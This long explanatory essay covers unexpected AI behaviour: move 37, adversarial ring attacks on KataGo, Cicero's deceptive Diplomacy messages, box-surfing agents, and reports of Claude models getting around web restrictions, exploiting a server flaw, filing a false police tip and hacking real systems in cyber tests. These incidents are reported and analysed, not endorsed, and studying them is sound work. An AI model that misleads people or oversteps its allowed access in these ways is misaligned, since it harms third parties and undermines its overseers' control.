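Accounts of move 37 nearly always give odds of 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind describes this as the chance "of being used", without specifying by whom. In a statement on Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, the European champion who lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in 2015, says the number came from AlphaGo's own calculations and was the chance "of a player selecting that move".

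The figure is therefore an estimate of how likely a person would be to play the move, not the chance that AlphaGo would play it. It didn't come from counting games, since a position that far into a game has rarely occurred before. The published network was trained to imitate strong players on a Go server, most of them weaker than Lee. AlphaGo also adjusted the network's probabilities before using them in its search, so the prior in the formula may have been higher or lower than 1 in 10,000.

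Odds of 1 in 10,000 are less remarkable than they sound. Most points on the board are bad places to play at any given moment, so a network that predicts good players' moves must give nearly all of them tiny probabilities. When AlphaGo chose its 37th move, at least 325 of the board's 361 points were empty. A random choice among 325 points would give each a chance of 1 in 325, about 30 times as high as 1 in 10,000. If 300 points had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a person would choose one of them 3 per cent of the time, or about twice in a game in which each side makes 75 moves.

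People also play moves as unlikely as move 37. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in game 4, which set up his only win of the match. Both moves became famous because they were unlikely and seemed to work.

### Was the move inevitable?

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that the title's question could mean two things. One is whether a second AlphaGo, trained from scratch in the same way, would have played the move. She thinks it might not have, and the training procedure supports this view, since it drew positions and opponents at random and another run might never have explored this sort of move enough to learn its value.

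The other question is whether the same trained program would have played move 37 again in the same position. Some randomness remained during play. AlphaGo chose rollout moves partly at random, and it randomly rotated or reflected the board before each network evaluation. Many processors also worked in parallel, so their results could arrive in a different order. The search's selection rule always takes the move with the highest total, so Bailey's additional claim that the program sampled moves from the imitation network during its search is a misreading.

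She concludes that AlphaGo "could easily" have chosen something else. That is reasonable for a retrained program but doubtful for the version that played in Seoul. Random errors tend to average out over many thousands of simulations, so if move 37 was well ahead of the alternatives, AlphaGo would have chosen it nearly every time. If two moves were almost level, it could have chosen either. Running the match version repeatedly from that position would settle the question.

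Bailey also argues that the idea must have come from self-play, because the imitation network gave the move a very low probability and the rollout policy had learned from human games. That leaves the value network, which was trained on self-play games. This is plausible, but the rollouts or the search could also explain the move. A rollout policy that plays like a weak human can still win more often from a good position, even if it would never have found the move that led there. The search may also have found strong continuations several moves deep that no network had initially rated highly.

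Silver said it should "come as no surprise" that such systems discover things people do not know. Bailey writes that she would have been more surprised if millions of games of self-play had led only to moves that people already played. Both made these remarks after the match, with the benefit of hindsight. But it was public in January 2016 that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning rather than for playing like a person, and that its search rule gave a bonus to neglected moves. A careful reader could have predicted from this that AlphaGo would sometimes play moves that experts reject, though not that it would do so on the fifth line at move 37.

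### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, the successor that DeepMind presented in 2017, had no human games to imitate. It learned much as AlphaZero did, starting from random play, with a single network and no rollouts. During training, the researchers mixed random noise, with a weight of 25 per cent, into the probabilities for the first move of each search, so that the search might try any legal move.

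After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues tracked how AlphaGo Zero played in the corners, where people have worked out standard sequences, called joseki, over centuries. The program found several of these by itself, and the researchers printed five with the hour at which each first appeared. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played a corner invasion that professionals also play often. Later it came to favour a variation of that invasion that people had not known.

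As with AlphaZero's chess openings, people who knew the traditional sequences could have predicted some of what AlphaGo Zero would learn. The order in which it learned was harder to predict from human knowledge. Beginners learn early about ladders, a pattern of repeated threats that can run across the board, but the researchers were surprised that AlphaGo Zero mastered them late.

The same paper compared the self-taught player with a network of the same design trained to imitate human games. The imitator predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Playing well had become partly separate from playing like an expert, so experts could no longer reliably predict a strong program's moves from what looked right to them.

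The 100–0 result also makes it less certain how good move 37 was. AlphaGo rated the move highly, but a stronger program soon beat AlphaGo in every game. The win against Lee shows only that the move was good enough, not that it was the best on the board. A better test would be to give a much stronger program the position and compare its estimated chances of winning after move 37 with those after the moves that experts expected.

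### What human players learned

Players soon began to use the programs' ideas. Silver said that people now consider the fifth-line shoulder hit reasonable, and that top players study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, some of which have become standard. Silver and colleagues describe a small sign of this in a practice game before the Seoul match. Fan Hui answered one of AlphaGo's moves, then decided afterwards that he preferred the reply the program had predicted he would play.

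A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues examined whether people were also playing better. Lanctot says it found that the creative moves of superhuman programs improved human play, and Dharna and colleagues add that players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. But an improvement after 2016 could have more than one cause. Some players may have memorised the programs' moves. Others may have used a program to check their own ideas and found good moves that no program had suggested. Players can also copy a move without knowing why it works, and getting the reason out of a network is a separate problem.

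An idea also stops being surprising once people adopt it. A network trained to imitate today's players would probably give a fifth-line shoulder hit a higher probability than AlphaGo's network did.

### An exponent of 9/4

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that move 37 signalled that AlphaGo's techniques were ready for real-world scientific problems. A single move in a board game could hardly establish that. Results in mathematics have since provided much stronger evidence that AI systems can discover things experts did not expect, and one of the clearest cases concerns a basic operation in computing.

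A matrix is a grid of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method in which doubling n multiplies the work by only seven, so the total grows as about n^2.81 (2^2.81 is about 7). The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It cannot be below 2, because every method must produce all n² entries of the answer.

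According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in this. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he recalls being sceptical because he knew of no strong argument either way.

Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.371177. In the autumn of 2026, an AI system at OpenAI lowered it to below 2.258 and then, in October, to 9/4 (2.25). OpenAI's proof showed that a method with this exponent exists but did not construct one. Other researchers soon produced their own versions of the proof. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026)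 both give explicit methods.

Pass's version begins with a trick for multiplying polynomials, which he generalised from OpenAI's proof. Suppose someone wants to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Instead of doing this directly, they multiply A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, up to some number c of them. If they shift the results into line and add them up, the terms in the middle cancel, leaving

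A·P₁ − z^c · A·P₍c₊₁₎

From this they can work back to all c + 1 products. The central part of one more product fits into the gap of zeros between the two remaining terms, so c multiplications give c + 2 results.

The saving is small, but it multiplies when the trick is repeated in many variables. Pass shows that a given c can reach any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the old record. For very large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2, which is 9/4. The method is useless in practice because its hidden constants are enormous.

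At that point ω could still have been 2. On 24 November, OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, which showed that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. As Maier explains, if a faster method existed, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that checks whether all the items in a list are different. A separate result proves that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the faster method is impossible. There is a formal version of the exponent result in the proof checker Lean.

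People had foreseen some of this. After fifty years of falling records, it was reasonable to expect a lower exponent, and it had to lie between 2 and 2.371177. The popular forecast of exactly 2 was wrong. Even Aaronson, who had kept an open mind about the number, did not expect a proof that it was above 2. He had thought such a proof would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

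Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that after the November proof was published, two outside mathematicians found that it also answered another old question, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed. On the way to its main theorem, the AI system had shown, without being asked, that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats grows faster than the length of the list.

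A computer can check a formal proof line by line, whether or not anyone expected the idea behind it, while experts could argue for years about how much move 37 contributed to a win. The lower bound also lets people predict the minimum number of operations that every future method of multiplying matrices will need, including any that AI systems find. By the formula Maier gives, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices will always take at least 1,000^(9/4)/2, or about 2.8 million, multiplications or divisions.

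## Can a superhuman player have weaknesses nobody foresaw?

Three days after move 37, AlphaGo lost the fourth game to Lee Sedol. Lee seemed to be losing that game too when he wedged a stone into the middle of the board at move 78. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, but its estimate of the game stayed favourable until around move 87, according to posts by Demis Hassabis quoted in 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*. It then played a run of poor moves and eventually resigned.

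Google estimated that move 78 was as unlikely as move 37, which may explain why AlphaGo's search had not prepared for it. That doesn't explain why AlphaGo replied badly, since the search could start from the new position once the stone was on the board. In a talk that June, Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, suggested two possible causes, which wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* summarises. The right reply may have been too many moves deep for the search to find, or the value network may have trained on too few similar positions. Huang confirmed neither, but said that the latest version played the position correctly. An audience member asked how many more holes like this AlphaGo had.

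David Silver of DeepMind has recalled that before the match, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a lasting misjudgement of the position, in about one game in five. He therefore predicted a score of 4–1, which was correct. But the team could not say which positions would cause delusions.

Silver later told Communications of the ACM, in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, that his team had collected 100 positions that produced delusions. AlphaZero judged all of them correctly without special training. He took this as evidence that trial and error will correct a system's mistakes if it runs for long enough. The result is good evidence about those 100 positions, but the list could only include positions people had already found.

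### An attacker that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used a computer to search for unknown weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns through self-play, much as AlphaZero did.

The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so training didn't push it to copy KataGo's style. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn very little, so training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

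The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. It got KataGo to pass, which can end the game, while a few of the adversary's stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under the rules for computer Go, that territory then counted for nothing. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against passing early, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

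They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training had. This adversary exploited a real weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

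| KataGo's simulations per move | Games played | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Search therefore helps, but it takes a lot of computation and is an incomplete defence.

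The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. A single scale of strength cannot describe these results, because it would have to put the adversary both above KataGo and below the amateurs.

Other programs had the same weakness. With no further training, and still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several more programs in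 the same way.

AlphaZero was not safe from this sort of attack either, despite its clean record on the 100 positions. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90 per cent of games when the replica did not search and 65 per cent when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

### Why self-play missed the rings

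A system's average ability and its worst-case ability can differ greatly. If p(s) is how often a situation s comes up and v(s) is how well the system does in it, average ability is the sum of p(s) · v(s) over all situations. Worst-case ability is the lowest v(s), however rare that situation is.

Suppose dangerous rings appear in one ordinary game in 100,000, and KataGo loses all of those games. Removing the flaw would raise its win rate by only 0.001 percentage points, too little to detect in any normal series of matches. The adversary makes rings come up in nearly every game, without making KataGo any worse at handling them.

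In self-play, the program trains on positions that its own moves produce, mostly ones that two strong players would reach. Both players use the same network, so they share its mistakes. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the player who owns it has no reason to avoid building it, and the opponent has no reason to try to capture it. The game ends without an attack on the ring, so training doesn't correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed the weaknesses that were easy to find. The remaining weaknesses are ones that the program's own style of play rarely exposes.

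Wang and colleagues note that idealized forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. But Go has far too many positions for a real program to train on them all, so the researchers knew before they started that KataGo must have weak spots. They could not have known that the weak spot they found would involve rings, or that it would be so large.

### Three attempts at a defence

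David Wu, KataGo's developer, first tried to fix the weakness by giving KataGo practice against the ring attack, which only partly worked. From December 2022, he started a small fraction of its training games (0.08 per cent at first) from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that ran just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for longer, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network running 4,096 simulations per move.

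In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of Wu's defence and two other defences. The table lists the attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
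| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Different kind of network | Ring, adapted | 65,536 | 78% |

Unlike the ring attacks, the "gift" attack involved the rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but the rule made the recapture illegal. This happened even though the network's input includes a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Searching more helped KataGo against this attack more than against the ring attacks, although *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that one ring attack's win rate fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 simulations to 27 per cent at 65,536.

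For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had practised against. But it still often lost to the attacker trained against its final version, and to a new attacker that used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defended program. The defence had some effect, because the new attacker won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations.

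The third defence tested Wu's explanation of the cause. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means it combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of its three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness. It lost 2.5 per cent of games even to the original adversary, which had not been trained against it.

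This makes self-play a more likely cause, but the experiment does not prove it, because all these programs are also deep neural networks. Lack of practice can't be the full explanation, since the defended versions had trained on many rings and still failed when the ring was larger or the stones inside it were arranged differently. A person would see these as minor variations on one trick, which a novice can learn to avoid from a short explanation.

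The first ring attack made later attacks more predictable. Anyone who had seen it could have guessed that most later attacks that worked reliably would also use rings, but not that KataGo would start giving away stones.

None of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested stopped a newly trained attacker, but the researchers do not rule out a secure Go program. Blocking known attacks takes little computing compared with finding them, which used 18 times as much in their nine rounds. A faster way of finding attacks would therefore let a program practise against many more. They also suggest training with a varied population of players, or letting the program keep learning while people attack it.

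### Does it matter if the positions never come up?

KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before they did. The weakness arguably makes no difference to a player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, because the quality of those reviews depends on its average ability.

The argument is much weaker if someone stands to gain from making the system fail. Finding the ring attack took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but Pelrine could learn it from game records. An attacker could also develop a method on a program that anyone can download and then use it on one whose workings are secret. A network that is no longer being trained can also lose to the same attack repeatedly, whereas a human player would watch for it after losing that way once.

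Rare failures can also happen without an attacker. Lee had no adversarial program to guide him in game 4, but by playing well he reached a position that AlphaGo misjudged. When a system has many users, some of them will create unusual situations by chance. If one question in 100,000 exposes a flaw in a chatbot, a billion questions will expose it about 10,000 times.

### Right once, or right every time

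Language models have uneven abilities too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants that change, for example, the names or the layout.

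Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, meaning the hardest things it can do, and hide its floor, meaning what it can do every time. They asked each model every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The score for a group is this chance multiplied across its four questions, so it requires sixteen right answers out of sixteen. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a group. Its ordinary score is 23/24, or 96 per cent. For the question with the mistake, the chance is 5/15, so its score for the group is only 33 per cent.

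The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, they averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Yet each of the top five got at least one right answer in every group, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

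Part of the drop occurs because sixteen tries give a model sixteen chances to fail. A model that failed at random 3 per cent of the time would get all sixteen right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models do better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

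Those failures are repeatable, but they are hard to predict from a model's answers to similar questions. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The models gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. Someone who had tested a model on those three would have had good reason to expect it to pass the fourth.

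How hard people find a question is an even worse guide to how hard a model will find it. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual ones.

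These percentages do not show how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models they used while writing the exam had answered wrongly. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody checked whether a person could get sixteen out of sixteen. People answered only the original questions, once each, and got 90.8 per cent right, less than the best models scored on a single try. The exam is good evidence that models are less reliable than their usual scores suggest, but it does not establish that they are less reliable than people.

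The exam also doesn't measure the worst case, because it includes only four versions of each question and no adversary looks for another that the model would fail. Adding a version could lower a group's score but never raise it, so even the best model's true worst-case score may be well below 92.4 per cent.

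## Do agents that use language deceive or break rules without being told to?

A Go program that makes a mistake can lose a game, but a program that writes to people can also mislead them, and one with internet access may act on other people's computers without permission. How often programs deceive people depends partly on what counts as deception. Philosophers and AI researchers define it differently, so the same message can be deceptive under one definition and not under another.

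### Intention, belief or effect

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Mahon, 2015) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Someone who passes on the wrong train time in good faith therefore deceives nobody. This definition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about whether a neural network has intentions or beliefs.

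*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some result other than the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues measure how far the listener's beliefs moved from the truth, which is looser still because an honest mistake can score as badly as a lie.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) keeps intention and belief but defines both by what a system would do in other circumstances. Roughly, a system believes something if it acts as it would if it knew that thing to be true. It intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for acting, a reason it would lose if the effect were certain to happen anyway. Facebook's bot asked for books that were worthless to it. If it would have asked for them even if its partner was already certain to hand over the hats, then fooling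 the partner was probably not its purpose.

A poker bluff shows how much these definitions differ. In the earlier example of 24 deals, the bettor bets with all six of her winning hands and three of her 18 losing ones. Before she acts, the caller gives her a 25 per cent chance of having a winner. After a bet, he should increase this to six in nine, or 67 per cent. If she is bluffing, his estimate has moved 42 points in the wrong direction, so the bluff counts as deception if we measure only its effect.

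But a caller who knows her strategy has no false belief. His 67 per cent is right given what he can see, and over all 24 deals her bets and checks leave him better informed, so it is doubtful that she systematically causes false beliefs. The traditional definition fits a human bluffer who wants her opponent to think she is strong, but it fits Libratus poorly because Libratus learned to bluff from regrets measured only in chips.

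None of these definitions refers to permission. Poker players accept bluffing when they sit down to play. That is a good reason not to blame a bluffer, but it doesn't settle whether the bluff deceived anyone.

### Cicero's silences

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. Nobody can win quickly without help from others, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

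Meta, formerly Facebook, built a program called Cicero to play this game. The team included Noam Brown, who had built Libratus, and Mike Lewis, who had worked on the bargaining bots. Bakhtin, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe the program in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

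Cicero had separate parts for planning and for writing. The planner predicted what every player would do and chose Cicero's orders. A language model trained on messages from human games then wrote to another player, using as input the orders Cicero currently planned to give and the orders it was trying to get the recipient to give. The researchers had labelled the training messages with such plans, so the model learned to write messages that matched them. This made Cicero's proposals useful to its allies, because they usually matched what it planned to do.

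It also created a problem, since a program that writes about its real plans may tell its victim about an attack. The researchers therefore added a filter. For each candidate message, the program estimated how the other players would act after reading it and how well its planned orders would then turn out. The filter removed any message that made the result worse. Suppose an attack on Belgium has a 70 per cent chance of success if the defender suspects nothing and a 30 per cent chance after a warning. The filter would remove an honest message about the attack but could allow a friendly remark about another part of the board.

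Cicero could therefore mislead a player without writing anything false. The filter removed true messages that would hurt Cicero's position and kept the rest, so a player about to lose Belgium might get a friendly message about Norway, or none at all. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, this could count as deception if the reason for the silence was to keep the player ignorant, which is close to what the filter calculated. Players could also learn to treat Cicero's silence as a warning if it often stopped writing before it attacked.

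Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful. Park and colleagues dispute this, citing games in which Cicero did more than withhold information. In one, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea at England's expense. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England trusted it. In another, a player asked where Cicero had been after a computer failure took it offline for ten minutes, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

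The girlfriend excuse is plainly false, but it probably had little to do with strategy. The planner controlled what Cicero wrote about its orders, not what it wrote about a telephone call. The language model was trained on people's messages, and people who disappear from an online game give excuses like that one. The excuse didn't harm Cicero's position, so there was no reason for the filter to block it.

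The North Sea case is more serious. Park and colleagues consider it premeditated. Going by Meta's account, Cicero could also have changed its plan after making the promise, since it made a new plan before each message. The messages alone fit both explanations. A record of the plan behind each one would show whether Cicero planned to defend England when it promised to. Either way, Meta describes only how each message related to the plan at that moment. England cared whether Cicero would keep its word, and nothing in the design made it do so.

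Another Meta program, Diplodocus, played the version of Diplomacy without messages, in which players communicate through their orders, for example by using an army to support a neighbour's attack. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and colleagues (2022) report a tournament with 62 people in which two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games.

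Both programs planned with a method that gives a set of orders, a, a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(u(a) / λ)

where τ(a) is how likely a person would be to give those orders, u(a) is how well they should turn out, and λ sets how closely the program imitates people. Suppose people in some position support their neighbour 90 per cent of the time and attack 10 per cent of the time. If attacking is better by an amount equal to λ, the formula gives it a probability of 23 per cent. A season later the neighbour's border is empty and attacking is better by three times λ, and the probability is 69 per cent.

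In this example, the program had no plan to betray anyone when it gave the support. It recalculated when the position changed and then attacked, which looks like feigned cooperation to the neighbour. A program could also really feign cooperation. The estimate u(a) includes later turns, so training can reward support that helps the program only because it leaves the neighbour exposed. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by removing the chance of a later attack and checking whether the program still gives the support.

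### Surfing on boxes

Cicero had to follow the rules of Diplomacy because the game's software accepted only legal orders. In a simulated physical world, agents can do whatever the simulator allows, which may be more than its programmers realise. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider, Markov and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI found this when they trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek.

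The hiders got +1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them, and −1 otherwise. The seekers got the reverse. The arena contained boxes and ramps that agents could move or lock in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Before each search, the hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers could not move. Agents got no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together and lock them into a shelter, so chasing no longer earned the seekers any reward. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against the shelter and climb over the wall. The hiders needed only about 10 million more games to learn to move the ramps out of reach and lock them before the search started.

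The seekers could not move a locked ramp to the shelter. But after about 380 million games in all, they were dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding the box across the arena to look down into the shelter. This worked because an agent could move a box it gripped, and the simulator did not check whether the agent was standing on the floor. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

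The researchers had not planned for the surfing, although they had the full code of the world where it happened. They knew each rule, but not everything the rules allowed in combination. Some early seeker must have ended up on a box by accident and moved it in a useful direction. The reward then made those actions a little more likely, as it did with odd phrases in the bargaining experiment.

Box surfing broke a rule that the researchers had assumed but never written down. It is not quite reward hacking, since the seekers were supposed to find the hiders and did. But in some versions of the game, where nothing penalised the hiders for leaving the play area, they sometimes learned to take a box and keep running away, which defeated the purpose of the game. Dharna and colleagues make the same distinction in their collection of anecdotes, separating systems that gamed the training signal from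 systems that broke the intended constraints of their environment. The collection includes a program that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success, and others that got around human oversight of tasks with physical objects.

Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad conduct and collected surprises that turned up during other work. Their collection is therefore good evidence that such behaviour can occur when nobody is looking for it. They also conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but 26 stories cannot establish that. People are more likely to remember and retell the funny ones, and nobody has counted the uneventful training runs, so surprises could occur in one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

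### From staged tests to real websites

Much of the best-known evidence about language models comes from tests of the kind that Dharna and colleagues mostly excluded. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on one such test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers had Claude discover that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of the company's chief executive told Claude to drop the matter, but Claude continued to raise the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle.

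A scenario like this shows that a model can disobey in that situation. The share of trials in which it disobeys is no guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose the situation for its potential to produce disobedience. Anthropic argues that its staged tests are useful because, once researchers have an example of an agent altering records or hiding a code change, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

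Other evidence comes from records of work done for other purposes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described Claude models acting on real websites in ways nobody intended. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms. They also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

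One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. On a site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic told the police nearly twelve weeks later, and they found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

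The message was false, but whether it was deceptive depends on the definition. No officer read it at the time, so it changed no one's beliefs and would score zero on a measure of effect. On the traditional definition, it was at most attempted deception, and only if the model was trying to make the police believe it. The model's instructions suggest a more ordinary explanation. A model that has to carry out an example task on a page with a form will probably fill in the form, and people who fill in tip forms write that they may have information. Even if that explanation is right, a detective who followed up the tip would still have wasted time on it.

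Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. This resembles reward hacking, and training could plausibly produce it. If a model is rewarded for finishing tasks but not for stopping, successful workarounds become more likely. This explanation is an inference from how reinforcement learning works, and the actions in the report do not prove it.

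How often all this happened is unknown. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed. Two other investigations give counts for conduct that Anthropic considers more severe. Both concern cybersecurity exercises, in which people tell a model to break into a test system.

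Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude broke into real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as severe.

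The second concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

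| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's test of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 3 of about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Everything in the wider scan | 4 of about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

These rates differ by a factor of millions because they measure different things. The first describes one model on one task where it could reach real targets. It is a rough estimate, since 43 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The last rate's denominator includes millions of transcripts in which Claude could not reach an outside system, so it mostly reflects how rarely Claude had the opportunity. The second and third rates also depend on the search finding every case. The wide scan found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but a weak test, because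 it doesn't show whether the scan would find incidents nobody knew about.

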